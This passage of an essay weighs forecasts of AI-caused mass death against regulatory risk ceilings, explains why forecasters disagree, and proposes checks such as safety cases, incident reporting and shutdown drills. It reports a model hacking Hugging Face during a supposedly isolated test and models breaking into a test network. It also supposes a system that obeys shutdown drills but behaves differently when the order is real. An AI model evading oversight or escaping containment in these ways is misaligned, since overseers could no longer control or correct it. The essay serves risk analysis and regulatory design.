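The third forecast, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

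| Forecast | Event | Period | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people | 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 1,200 |
| AI dashboard | AI kills at least 10% of people | Next 12 months | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI dashboard | AI kills at least 10% of people | September 2026 to 2030 | 1 in 900 |
| AI dashboard | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 350 |
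| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | At least 1 in 95 |

The British ceiling on individual risk allows a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year for the smaller event. The expert panel's rates are slightly below that limit, and the dashboard's rate for the 2030s and 2040s is almost three times the limit. Hubinger's rate is more than a hundred times the British ceiling for extinction. All of these forecasts are far above the American goal.

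#### Why forecasters disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of catastrophe, and less severe definitions give higher probabilities. The institute describes a 25% estimate by Dario Amodei as a chance of human extinction, while Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes his 10% to 25% as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, a catastrophe could mean a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths, compared with 800 million deaths in the smaller reference event. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, a rate of at least 1 in 47 a year for each of the 18.

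Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The expert panel puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about how disasters would unfold, and some expected smaller ones to frighten people into adopting stricter rules before any could kill that many people.

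Estimates of AI risk remain far apart even after people discuss the evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12%. Those figures are equivalent to yearly risks of about 1 in 340 and 1 in 62,000.

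Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Some forecasters have earned more trust than that on ordinary questions, and the institute reports that an AI model matched its best human forecasters in July 2026. But people can check ordinary forecasts within months. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gives 1 in 10,000, both will expect a decade without one, and such a decade won't show which of them was right.

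### A rate that moves

An average risk does not show how the risk changes over time. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but fears systems that improve themselves. Similarly, the dashboard's rate is nearly thirty times higher in the 2030s and 2040s than in the coming year.

Suppose the risk doubles every year for a decade, from about 1 in 9,700 to about 1 in 20, and comes to 10% in total. Someone who believed this would give almost the same figure for next year as the one on the dashboard, and would see a 95% chance of nine years without a catastrophe. But the tenth year would be as dangerous as the first nine together, so a regulator who relied on the record so far would feel safest just before the most dangerous year.

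AI systems' abilities can change within months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December the institute published results from a much harder network, which had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

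The test in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. The testers had switched off the safeguards that apply in public use, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. But a safety argument written in April could reasonably have assumed that no AI system could break into a well-designed network on its own, and by December that assumption was unsafe.

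### What inspectors could check

Australian dam engineers set their floor at the lowest risk they thought anyone could realistically assure. An AI regime could do the same, but it would still need something inspectors could verify.

Developers could write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Inspectors can check each claim and hire a red team to attack the argument. Touzet and colleagues recommend using risk models as evidence for safety cases. They point out that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because it doesn't try to cover every way a system could cause harm or to estimate how likely each one is. Ord and colleagues' formula applies even to a very good safety case.

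Incident reports would provide evidence independent of the developer's argument. Maxwell notes that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a test that was supposed to be isolated, and that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. A precursor analyst would ask which safeguards remained after such a hack and how likely they were to fail. Regulators could also compare forecasts of smaller disasters with how often they happen. The institute's panel gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. If such events happen much more often than this forecast implies, the panel's 2% for the larger catastrophe is probably too low as well. This works only if companies can detect incidents and have to report them.

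Limits on the conditions for running a system are the easiest to check. A rule could forbid running any system above some capability threshold unless outside inspectors can shut down every copy within an hour. Inspectors can test that with drills. By the rule of three, 3,000 drills without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a shutdown fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If a disaster also had to get past two other equally reliable safeguards, and all three were fully independent, they would all fail together only one time in a billion.

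The difficulty is again that the safeguards may not fail independently. A system capable enough to defeat one might defeat all three, just as the tsunami disabled several generators. It might also recognise a drill and obey, then behave differently when the order was real. Touzet and colleagues want research into AI systems that would let engineers prove that some failures can't happen.

Until then, a regulator could at least stop approvals from remaining in force after the evidence for them is out of date. Each approval could lapse after six months, or as soon as a new model passed a test that models had to fail for the safety case to hold.
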